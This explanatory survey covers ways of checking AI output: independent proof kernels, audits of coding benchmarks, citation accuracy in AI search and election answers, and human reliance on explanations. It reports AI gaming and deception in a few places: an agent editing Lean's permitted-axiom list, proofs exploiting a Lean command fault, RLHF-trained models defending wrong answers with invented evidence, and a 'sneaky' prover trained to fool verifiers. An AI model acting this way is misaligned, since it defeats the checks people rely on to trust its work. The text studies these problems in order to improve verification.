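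Con-ron, a Rust translation of con-leche, addresses the last of these. Breitner used AI to produce the translation, then used a tool called Aeneas to prove that it follows the same checking method. If a compiler bug made con-leche accept a false proof, con-ron would accept it too only if a different compiler had a matching bug. Lean now comes with both kernels, as well as nanoda and lean4lean, and a single command runs them all.

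Claude also helped find the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the same family of models wrote the argument and one of its checkers, con-leche. This would be worrying if con-leche were the only checker, but the official kernel and nanoda also accepted the proof, and people wrote both of those without knowing this proof would exist.

### Is rechecking worth the trouble?

In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Lawrence Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts the value of independent checkers. Writing two days after the report of the Collatz bug, he said he knew of no case in which one had caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares storing complete proofs for rechecking to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find, when the first car breaks down, that the spare doesn't work either. Paulson prefers a tradition going back to Robin Milner, in which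 a proof assistant doesn't need to store proofs because the programming language ensures that only a few basic functions can create a theorem.

Nanoda caught all the bugs that Selsam found after Paulson wrote, which partly answers Paulson's objection. But those bugs were test cases, and nobody had tried to use them to pass off a false theorem. The Riemann hypothesis is a better argument for storing proofs. The export allowed people to run the proof through kernels written in several programming languages within a day. With Milner's method alone, a doubter could have rerun the files only in the system that had already accepted them.

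Paulson's advice to keep kernels small is harder to dismiss. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated definitions, while Isabelle and its relatives construct such definitions from a few simple principles outside the kernel, where a mistake cannot create a contradiction. The Collatz bug was in Lean's built-in rules. Breitner thinks the theory behind the rules was always plausible, but concedes that implementing them involves messy bookkeeping. In practice, Lean's developers seem to be moving in Paulson's direction. Breitner's abandoned checker produced a tool that builds all of these complicated definitions from five basic ones, and the developers are simplifying the rules to make kernels easier to write.

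Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton, who helped open the debate about program proofs in 1979, reject the whole approach. In *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026), they argue that anyone who accepts a proof checked by Lean must trust the AI model's reasoning, the translation into Lean, the kernel, the compiler and the operating system. They cite Ken Thompson's 1984 demonstration that a compiler can plant a hidden flaw in a program whose source code looks perfect. They also point out that OpenAI had to withdraw some of the 722 papers it released in October.

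Part of this list is wrong. No one has to trust the model's reasoning, since whether the kernel accepts a proof doesn't depend on where the proof came from. The retractions aren't evidence against Lean either. The three that Buzzard mentions were due to a sign error, and none of those papers came with Lean code. DeMillo and Lipton attribute nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to "shared architectural blind spots", but de Moura's more detailed account describes two unrelated bugs.

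Thompson's point is correct, but it applies to every computer, including the pocket calculator that gives 408 for 17 × 24. It shows that a computer check can't provide certainty, but not how likely an error is. When a proof is checked with several kernels, compilers and machines, an error goes unnoticed only if they all fail in the same way. Nobody has measured the remaining risk for a proof that has passed all the current kernels, but it is probably much smaller than the risk in an ordinary published proof, which a few referees have read once.

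DeMillo and Lipton's more serious worry is what they call a "single point of collapse". If one false result got into a shared library, people could derive anything from it, and thousands of later proofs might depend on it before anyone noticed. The best protection is to store the proofs, so that after fixing a bug, the developers can run the whole library through the corrected kernel. Any proof that needed the bug will then fail. This works only for bugs that somebody has found, so it matters that people keep looking.

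Another common fear is that an AI agent will exploit a kernel bug because this is easier than proving the theorem. Breitner considers this theoretical so far, and he has seen no agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had asked it to. DeepSeek's model comes close to a counterexample, since its proofs used a fault in one of Lean's commands, though not in the kernel, as does the agent that edited the list of permitted axioms. For now, the software and settings around the kernel look like the weaker point, and a user can protect them with little effort by checking the axioms and running the kernels separately.

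Size may become the bigger obstacle. Sutherland recommends about 100 GB of memory for repeating the full comparison on the Riemann hypothesis, which few people have at home. De Moura mentions one project with more than 50 million lines and proposals for libraries of over a billion, and says the current way of using external kernels will not scale to that size. Most people will have to rely on reports from those who have the machines, but they can ask which kernels ran, in which versions, and on which file.

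### Rechecking the work of older provers

Automated theorem provers, which existed long before language models, search for proofs by fixed rules. They are large, heavily optimized programs without a small kernel, so a bug almost anywhere in them can produce a false proof. Many proof assistants use these provers but check their results, either by rebuilding the proof in their own system or by passing it to a checker that someone has proved correct.

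Rebuilding proofs can be difficult because the provers' output leaves out details. In *Formal Verification of Proofs from Automated Theorem Provers for Higher-Order Logic*, Taprogge, Blanqui and Steen (2026) translated the rules of a prover called Leo-III into the language of Lambdapi, a proof assistant with its own checker. They also extended Leo-III to write out its steps in that language. Their prototype rebuilds about 80% of the steps automatically, and they found several bugs in Leo-III during the work.

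A proof is fully checked only if every step goes through, so even if 80% of steps do, far fewer than 80% of proofs may be fully checked. If each step had an independent 80% chance of going through, a ten-step proof would be fully checked only about 11% of the time. Some tools avoid the translation by using a different prover to prove each step again. Taprogge and colleagues accept that this makes an error less likely, but it usually gives no formal guarantee because the second prover may have bugs too.

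## Checking code with tests and factual answers with sources

Few AI answers come with a formal proof. Programmers usually run tests on the code instead, and people who ask factual questions look at the web pages the answer cites. Both checks are quick but incomplete. Tests try the program on only a few of its many possible inputs, and a source shows only that someone else has made the same statement.

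### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. Suppose an AI system writes a leap-year function that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. The function passes every test with a year from 1901 to 2099, but it is wrong about 1900 and 2100, which are not leap years. A pass shows that the program gave the expected output for that input, on that occasion and on that machine. A user can only infer that it will do so for other inputs.

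The strength of this inference depends on how the tester chose the inputs. The pattern of leap years repeats every 400 years, and the function gives the wrong answer for three years in each cycle. If a tester picks 100 years at random, there is about a 47% chance that all the tests pass. A tester who knows the rule about centuries can expose the mistake with a single test, for 1900. An AI system that left this rule out of the function may well leave it out of the tests too, so tests from the same source as the code are weaker evidence.

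Nearly all sets of tests are unsound, meaning they can pass a wrong program, because most programs have too many possible inputs to try them all. Audits of widely used tests have found that they are often incomplete too, meaning they reject some correct programs, even though completeness seems easier to achieve.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

These audits concern benchmarks, which are collections of tasks that developers use to compare models. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, based on problems that programmers had already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code without seeing the tests. Its change has to pass tests that failed before the original fix, without breaking any that already passed.

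OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older collection, three to a task, and removed those they considered unfair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company gave up on the benchmark 18 months later. It had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

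In 49 of the 82, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One task is to make a diagram-drawing tool read Python's type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of data a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't mention that name, so a working solution that names its function something else fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't mention. For example, a task from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

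The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. If all the other 362 were sound, 16.4% of the whole benchmark would still be faulty, well above the 5% to 10% that the research group Epoch AI was confident in. The audit was also much better at finding tests that reject right answers than tests that accept wrong ones, because o3 would probably have passed a task with very weak tests repeatedly, and the engineers would never have looked at it.

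OpenAI's other objection was contamination, which occurs when a model's training data includes the tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a setting called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned this setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks.

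Contamination makes a model's score weaker evidence of how well it will perform on new problems, because a programmer with a new bug needs a solution that isn't in the training data. A fix can still work despite contamination.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that 200 tasks were found to be broken when AI agents reviewed them and a researcher made the final judgement, while human engineers found 249. The company estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

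This audit also looked for tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents' review. The 80.3% pass rate means about 587 passes, but even the lower count of broken tasks leaves only 531 sound ones. At least 56 passes must therefore have come from broken tasks, which suggests that such tasks don't only lower scores. The score doesn't show whether the model guessed an unstated requirement, remembered it from training or got an incomplete fix past weak tests.

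### Would a maintainer accept the change?

Even good tests leave out much of what programmers want from a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments that compared test results with the decisions of maintainers, the people who decide whether to merge a change into an open-source project's code. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. As a measure of their strictness, they also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only about 68% of them. They did not know who or what had written each change. After an adjustment for their strictness, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that had passed the tests.

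Maintainers rejected some because they failed to fix the problem or broke other code, but rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, so the result does not mean that half were wrong. The models had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor can respond to comments and try again. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

The maintainers also looked at 31 changes from 27 tasks that had failed the tests, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix in only one task. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit because the two measured different things. OpenAI counted tests that could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged solutions that had actually failed, and a bad solution fails whether or not the test is fair. With only 27 tasks, chance may also explain part of the difference.

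FrontierCode is a benchmark designed to reflect the judgement of project maintainers. For the first version, more than 20 developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines several kinds of check. Cognition, which makes the benchmark, also sells a coding agent called Devin, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

| What a maintainer wants to know | How FrontierCode checks it |
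|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | Runs tests, which a language model can first adapt to the names used in the solution |
| Does it break other code or formatting rules? | Runs the project's build and checking commands |
| Do the tests that come with it detect the bug? | Runs them on the old code, where they must fail |
| Does it alter only what it needs to? | Limits which files may change and by how much |
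| Is it readable and consistent with the project? | Has a language model grade it against written criteria |

If an AI system fixes a bug and supplies a test for the fix, the user can easily run that test on the code from before the fix. If the test passes there, it doesn't test the fix. A test that fails on the old code may still be a poor one, since it might fail only because it calls a function that didn't exist yet.

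One FrontierCode task shows what ordinary tests miss. The model had to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so a test of the output would pass. But if someone later changed the function to write warnings to a file, the file would contain only the first line of that warning. The maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the change.

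Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a harder version of the benchmark, with tasks from 55% more projects and 43% more criteria that a change must meet to be merged. Some of these criteria concern thoroughness, such as expecting the model to fix a bug in two places when the request mentions only one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 54.6% on the previous version and 45.5% on this one, while Grok 4.7's score fell from 47.6% to 28.6%.

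A change scores 0 if it fails any essential criterion and otherwise scores up to 100% depending on its quality, so a model's average score is not the share of its changes that a maintainer would merge. Since no change can score more than 100%, at least 45.5% of Opus 5.5's changes met all the essential criteria, and the true share is probably higher.

Maintainers make mistakes too. In 80% of the tasks in FrontierCode 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project originally merged, often because reviewers found problems in unusual cases. In one project, an AI agent auditing the task found a security hole in the merged code.

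Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode makes 81% fewer grading errors than other leading benchmarks, but elsewhere they say it accepts 81% fewer wrong solutions than SWE-Bench Pro alone. Outsiders would need the tasks to check which claim is right, and the company did not plan to release them because models might then learn them in training. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues that nobody should publish a ranking without an audit trail. This would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, contamination checks and a second score on a cleaner set of tasks. Benchmark developers could publish most of this without revealing the tasks, although descriptions of hidden requirements might reveal some of the answers.

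### Sources that readers can open

For factual answers, "verifiable" often means that a reader can open a source that supports the statement. Wikipedia uses the word this way. Its policy requires that people can check that information comes from a reliable source, and for years it described the standard as "verifiability, not truth". If every newspaper says that a concert took place on a Wednesday, an editor who was there and knows it was a Tuesday is not allowed to correct the article from memory. The rule makes sense for an encyclopedia that strangers write together, because other editors can check the newspapers but not someone's memory.

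A reader who opens a source can check whether it makes the statement. To judge whether the statement is true, the reader also needs to know where the source got its information. In October 2026 the polling firm Wedgewood Polls admitted fabricating survey data. According to Innovating for the Public Good's *FAKE POLLS, MISLEADING AI ANSWERS* (2026), AI systems had used the firm's polls in answers about 15 races in the US midterm elections. The New York Times and several other organisations that collect polls had also listed them, so someone who checked a chatbot's figure against those lists would have found it there.

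Four lists that copied the same invented poll are no better evidence than one. The fraud became known after FiftyPlusOne, one of the organisations that had listed the polls, obtained raw data from the firm and investigated it. Few readers could have done this, and they could not have known from the chatbot's citations that they needed to.

### Citation recall and precision

Researchers use two measures of how well citations support an answer. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Suppose an answer has 10 sentences and 12 citations. If the citations fully support 8 of the sentences, recall is 80%. If 9 of the citations support their sentence, precision is 75%.

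Sources fully support a sentence when they cover everything in it. A page that gives only a museum's opening date does not fully support the sentence "The museum opened in 1894 and has 40,000 exhibits." A second page that gives the number of exhibits would complete the support. So 9 good citations can support 8 sentences if one sentence needs two of them.

Low recall means that many sentences lack an adequate source and the reader has to find one, while low precision means that the reader wastes time on pages that do not help. A system that cites one sentence correctly and leaves the rest without sources has perfect precision but very low recall. Neither measure shows how much of the answer is true, because an unsupported sentence may be right and a supporting page may be wrong.

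*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) used these measures to audit four early AI search engines, Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. Human raters judged whether the cited pages supported the answers. Average recall was 51.5%, so about half of the sentences had full support, and average precision was 74.5%. Answers that the raters found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. The systems have changed a great deal since, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

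### Audits in 2025 and 2026

In later audits, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether AI search tools could identify where quotations came from. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Search was confidently wrong in 146 of 200 attempts in the first test. In a 2025 follow-up, AI search tools cited the wrong news source 60% of the time. The task is hard because the tool has to find one particular article, and many people never ask for anything like it.

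*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a broader study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, covered about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed the answers, which were in 14 languages, and found serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy problems in 20%. Some answers may therefore have been accurate but hard for readers to confirm, because their sources were missing, wrong or misleading.

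Several organisations tested chatbots before the US midterms in November 2026, and the failure rates depend heavily on what each study counted as a failure. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, which asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) reports on another study that also counted incomplete answers. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) summarises a third, commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good.

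| Answers assessed | What counted as a failure | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| News, 2025 (European Broadcasting Union and BBC) | At least one significant problem of any kind | 45% |
| Elections, May 2026 (Forum AI) | A fault in accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |
| Elections, May 2026 (Forum AI) | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Voting, September 2026 (reported by Nix) | Incomplete or outdated information | Nearly a third |
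| Voting rules and deadlines, October 2026 (Gardner) | A wrong or outdated fact | 13.9% |

The two Forum AI rows cover the same answers, but one figure is two and a half times the other. The May and October studies also used different questions, systems and standards, so the fall from 36% to 13.9% is not good evidence that chatbots improved.

The October figure comes from the nonprofit's second interim report, *AI Midterms Part 2*. Its researchers put common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions to seven AI systems, using the same wording. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races, although the error rates come from a smaller sample. Of the answers about voting rules and deadlines, 5.9% contained an error that could have misled a voter, for example by making them miss a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with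 one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had got comparable results on the ordinary website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). If so, the result still largely holds for ordinary users.

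In the same study, only 15% of the citations to official sources in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish. A page in English may support the whole answer, but a voter who reads only Spanish cannot use it to check. The systems also failed to answer 32% of the Spanish questions about voting, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

Poor sources can cause errors even when a chatbot reports them accurately. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. The chatbots often made mistakes because they cited websites with wrong information, and many of those sites seemed to be partly AI-generated. Checking that the citations match the answer would not reveal these mistakes, so a voter who wants to know the registration deadline would do better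 to look at the election office's page instead of the cited sites.

### Did the model use the source it cites?

A page can support a sentence without having played any part in producing it. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia. The model learned during training that it is Canberra, so it writes that answer, then finds and cites a page that agrees. The citation is accurate, but the model would have given the same answer if the page had not existed. To test for this, researchers can edit the page to name Sydney and ask again. If the model still cites it for Canberra, the answer probably did not depend on the page.

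Someone who only wants to know whether a particular sentence is true usually doesn't need to know how the model came up with it. A reliable page that supports the sentence is good evidence either way. For instance, a lawyer who has to check the cases in a court filing can confirm that each case exists and supports the argument without knowing how the model found it.

Whether a model wrote an answer from the sources it cites matters more when the reader checks only a few sentences and relies on the rest. Suppose a report on a drug has 30 sentences, and the reader checks five and finds that official medical pages support them. The reader may conclude that the whole report is based on such pages. If the model wrote it from memory and added citations afterwards, some of the other sentences may come from an old forum post. The five checked sentences are still well supported, but they are weaker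 evidence about the other 25 than the reader thinks.

Citations can also hide disagreement between sources. A system might read five pages, find that two contradict its answer, and cite only the other three. Each citation would pass a check, but the reader would never learn about the disagreement. A record of everything the system read would help. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) provides such a record of what five models searched for, found and cited when asked about the 2026 Senate races. With a record like this, a reader could look at the pages a model found but did not cite. The record would still not show which page influenced a particular sentence, or what the model remembered from training.

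Publishers also benefit from citations, which give them credit and may bring them readers. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) reports that ChatGPT was the worst of four chatbots at crediting the news outlets it drew on. Missing credit also affects the reader. If two chatbots cite different newspapers but both took the story from the same uncredited report, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

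## What people catch and miss when they check AI answers

Because the reader makes the final judgement, sources and explanations help only if they make the reader better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can measure this by showing people right and wrong answers and counting how many of each they accept. In several such experiments, people who saw an explanation accepted more of the right answers and more of the wrong ones.

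### When an explanation helps a decision

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that when an AI system makes a recommendation and a person makes the final decision, an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. The paper measures success by complementary performance, meaning that the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

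This is a stricter test than asking whether the explanation improved the person's decisions. Suppose the system is right 90% of the time and the person 70%. If the explanation persuades the person to agree every time, their score rises to 90%, but their own judgment adds nothing. To get above 90%, they have to reject some of the wrong recommendations without rejecting too many right ones.

In one of Fok and Weld's examples, a system is asked whether there is a way through a maze. If it answers only "yes", the person must either solve the maze or trust the answer. If it also draws a route, the person can check whether the route crosses a wall. A route that crosses no walls is a certificate for "yes". If the route does cross a wall, the answer may still be "yes", because another route may exist.

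Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let people check an answer without redoing the task. Suppose a system classifies a film review as positive and highlights the words that influenced it most, including praise for the special effects. The highlighted words are positive, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. Someone who reads only the highlights will accept the wrong answer, and they would have to read the whole review to find the mistake. Highlighting does work for the question "Where was Albert Einstein born?", because the words "born in Ulm" in a trusted biography are enough to settle it.

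Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanation let people verify the system's recommendation in five of them, and in all five the person and the system together did better than either alone. In the 24 where they judged that it didn't, the person and the system together did better than either alone in only three, and in those three they also did so when people saw just the recommendation and the system's confidence.

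This split is less impressive than it looks, because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known. For example, two of the studies used a model's arguments to help people with multiple-choice questions about long texts. Fok and Weld counted the arguments as checkable in the study where people could interact with the model and as uncheckable in the other, but someone else might have classified both the same way.

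Predictions made in advance would be a better test, and Fok and Weld make one. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which is nearest. They expect that drawing only the shortest route to the exit the AI recommends won't help, because the person has nothing to compare it with, but that drawing the shortest route to each exit will. Even then, the person has to trust that each route is the shortest, so they can check only part of the answer. If the three routes helped anyway, Fok and Weld would need to specify how much verification is enough. They accept that verification is a matter of degree, which is realistic but makes their theory harder to refute.

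Perfect checking may also add little to accuracy. In another of their examples, an image classifier is right only 10% of the time, but Avery and Blake can always tell when it is. They accept its right answers and classify the rest themselves. Avery, who is right 80% of the time alone, reaches 10% + 90% × 0.8 = 82%, and Blake, who is right 50% of the time, reaches 55%.

### Faithful explanations and checkable ones

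An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached its answer. Many researchers have tried to make explanations more faithful, but Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, faithfulness matters much less than whether the person can check the answer.

Suppose a model has memorized from its training that 8,051 is 83 × 97. Asked to explain, it writes that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7). This explanation is unfaithful, because the model didn't find the factors that way, but a reader can check every step and be sure of the answer. A bank might publish the exact weight its credit-scoring formula gives to each of 200 facts about an applicant. That explanation is completely faithful, and a loan officer could use it to recalculate the score, but the officer still wouldn't know whether the applicant will repay.

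The loan officer's task is difficult partly because repayment depends on events that haven't happened yet. Of two applicants with identical records, one may repay and the other default. Researchers often call reliance "appropriate" when a person accepts right recommendations and rejects wrong ones. By that standard, the officer should have trusted the system about one applicant and not the other, though nothing distinguished them at the time. Fok and Weld would instead ask whether the officer had reason to expect the system to do better than the officer.

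Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know how a model will behave in other cases. If a system diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung, a doctor has reason to worry about how the system works. But the diagnosis may still be right, so the doctor has to examine the scan anyway. Fok and Weld think such revealing explanations are rare, because systems often make mistakes for reasons that look sensible, as with the film review.

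### Explanations, sources and inconsistencies

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied which features of a chatbot's answer affect how much people rely on it. They first had people think aloud while using a chatbot, then ran a controlled experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Clickable sources increased reliance on correct answers and reduced it on incorrect ones. People also relied less on incorrect answers when the explanation contradicted itself.

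Readers can end up worse off if explanations lead them to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones. In a hypothetical case, readers accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones without explanations, and 90% and 60% with them. If half of all answers are right, the share of accepted answers that are right falls from about 67% to 60%. The readers miss fewer right answers, but they would probably feel more confident than they should.

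The result for inconsistencies fits Fok and Weld's theory only loosely. If an explanation gives a building's height as 90 metres in one sentence and 120 in the next, at least one figure is wrong, but the reader can't tell which. The contradiction gives the reader a reason to look further, but it doesn't let them verify the answer. It also helps only when a mistake produces a contradiction, and a model that writes more coherently may produce fewer of them.

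Studies of earlier systems found similar results. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation, whether or not it was correct. In a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues, showing people examples to compare with the case in front of them helped, but showing them which features had influenced the system did not.

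Experts can make the same mistakes. *VArify* (2026), which describes a tool for checking AI answers in food science, cites a study by Li and colleagues of specialists in knowledge graphs, which are networks of linked facts. These specialists sometimes put too much trust in wrong answers that came with helpful-looking diagrams.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seeing a model's written reasoning helps people judge its answers. In the study, 19 undergraduates judged a model's answers to competition-style maths problems, drawn from a set of 40 in which half the answers were wrong. Each student judged eight answers without the reasoning and eight with it. They were right 83.6% of the time without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. That is a difference of only four judgements out of 152 of each kind, so it doesn't show that the reasoning did any harm.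 But it makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for students who could already judge most of the answers correctly.

Small language models judging the same answers improved much more when shown the reasoning, from 55.0% to 84.8%. Part of this improvement comes from the researchers' choice of problems where a model's quick judgements were wrong about half the time. When the models could think briefly before judging, they reached 85.0% without seeing the reasoning. The reasoning seems to help mainly those who can't, or don't, work on the problem themselves.

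### The effort of checking

People may also accept wrong answers because checking them doesn't seem worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this idea in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), using mazes and a simulated AI in five studies with 731 participants. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong answers when they had an explanation that was easy to check. They also accepted fewer when a correct answer earned them more money. These results suggest that designers can reduce over-reliance by making answers easier to check.

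In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a quarter of the participants said they decided whether to check an answer based on the expected consequences of a mistake. One was more likely to check if a mistake would do more damage, if they knew too little to judge the answer themselves, or if the answer seemed illogical. The first two are sensible reasons to check, but the third is less useful because language models' mistakes often seem logical. Another participant checked only answers that seemed wrong or unclear, which would miss the most convincing mistakes.

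Some interfaces are designed to force people to think, for example by delaying the recommendation or asking for their own judgement first. Zhu and colleagues summarise the research as showing that these measures reduce over-reliance but don't make reliance more appropriate overall. People who become more suspicious of every answer will reject more wrong answers but also more right ones. These measures also take time and don't show people where in the answer to look.

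### When training rewards convincing answers

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the raters can't tell whether an answer is correct, this training rewards the model for seeming correct. Wen and colleagues measured the effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge either programs written for coding problems or answers to questions about long texts. The training made the models better at convincing people but not at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on the reading task and 18.3% on the programming task.

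Nobody had trained the models to deceive. On the reading task, they learned to defend wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. On the programming task, they wrote incorrect code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

Zhu and colleagues looked for the same problem in later models, using three small language models as raters instead of people. They sorted answers into four groups, depending on whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly without seeing the reasoning. They then measured how often raters in each group judged correctly when they saw the reasoning, and averaged the four rates. A rater that accepts everything scores 100% in two groups and 0% in the other two, so its average is 50%, no better than chance, even if the model that wrote the answers is nearly always right.

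The researchers studied Tulu 3.1, a small model whose training stages are public, among other models. In one stage, it learned to favour the preferred answer in each pair it was shown. Before this stage, raters who read the model's written reasoning caught 71.7% of the wrong answers to school maths problems that they had previously accepted. After it, they caught only 60.2%. The researchers suggest that the training made all the answers more fluent and so removed signs that something was wrong.

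They also compared seven models and found that the most accurate tended to make the mistakes that were hardest to check. This may simply be because a better model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining mistakes are on hard ones, where anyone would struggle to see them. Sorting the answers by whether raters could judge them beforehand only partly corrects for this. The comparison between training stages has the same weakness, though it is milder when the model's size and the test stay the same. The reason may not matter much to users, because the remaining wrong answers are harder to notice either way.

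Two methods helped the raters, and both brought in outside information. For maths, a model compared the solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they conflicted. For factual questions, the model added the results of an external fact-check. Rewriting the reasoning in a different style didn't help, nor did wording that expressed the right degree of confidence.

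### Prover–verifier games

Developers can also reward a model for writing answers that are easy to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to school maths problems, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover earned rewards for convincing the verifier of correct solutions in its "helpful" role and of wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the verifier on both kinds of solution, so that tricks from one round would be less likely to work in the next. To succeed, the helpful prover had to write solutions that even a weak checker could recognise as correct.

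The researchers then asked people to judge solutions under time pressure. As the helpful prover's training went on, people judged its solutions more accurately, even though it had been trained to convince a small model, not people. When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct final answers, its solutions became harder for people to check.

The model trained to be checkable gained only about half as much accuracy as the one trained purely to be correct, a shortfall the researchers called a "legibility tax". A user who can spot and discard wrong answers may still prefer the checkable model, but a user who accepts every answer would be better off with the more accurate one.

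People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on, so the same game can train a model to deceive. As with other trained verifiers, nobody had proved that this one rejects wrong answers. The verifier stands in for a human reader, so it is useful only where the things that are easy or hard for it to check are also easy or hard for people.

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) try to avoid the loss of accuracy by using two models. The first is trained only to be correct, and it solves the problem. The second learns to rewrite the solution so that a verifier can check it, without changing the answer. The rewritten solution may no longer reflect how the first model found the answer. On Fok and Weld's view, this is acceptable for a single decision if the reader can confirm the steps.

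### Expert review of AI mathematics in 2026

In the studies by Wen, Kirchner and their colleagues, people judged answers under time pressure. Mathematicians who review AI-written proofs have more time, but the proofs are much harder. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* presented attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a test of research-level mathematics, and noted that it is hard to tell whether such proofs are correct without expert review. One attempt initially seemed likely to be correct, but no longer did after experts and others criticized it.

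Human reviewers also examined the ten results that OpenAI released in August, including the disputed one on the Connes conjecture. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) looked at 18 reports on these results, with at least one on each. As of September, none of the reports' findings stood as a confirmed, substantive error in a main result. The reports varied greatly in depth, though, and failing to find an error in a proof is much weaker evidence that it is correct than checking every step.

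| Result | Support from reviewers and later papers | What remained unchecked or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Bound on packing spheres in many dimensions | One report recalculated its main constant, about 0.6044 | The reviewers did not rederive every estimate |
| Groups that refute the Connes conjecture | One report judged the construction sound, and Zhou's separate pair of groups also refutes the conjecture | OpenAI claims an infinite family of such groups, which Zhou's paper does not reproduce |
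| Difficulty of the closest vector problem | Song proved a stronger version | The two results must use matching definitions |
| Ehrhart's volume conjecture | Neither of two reports confirmed an error | One reviewer asked for major revision because key steps were too compressed to check |

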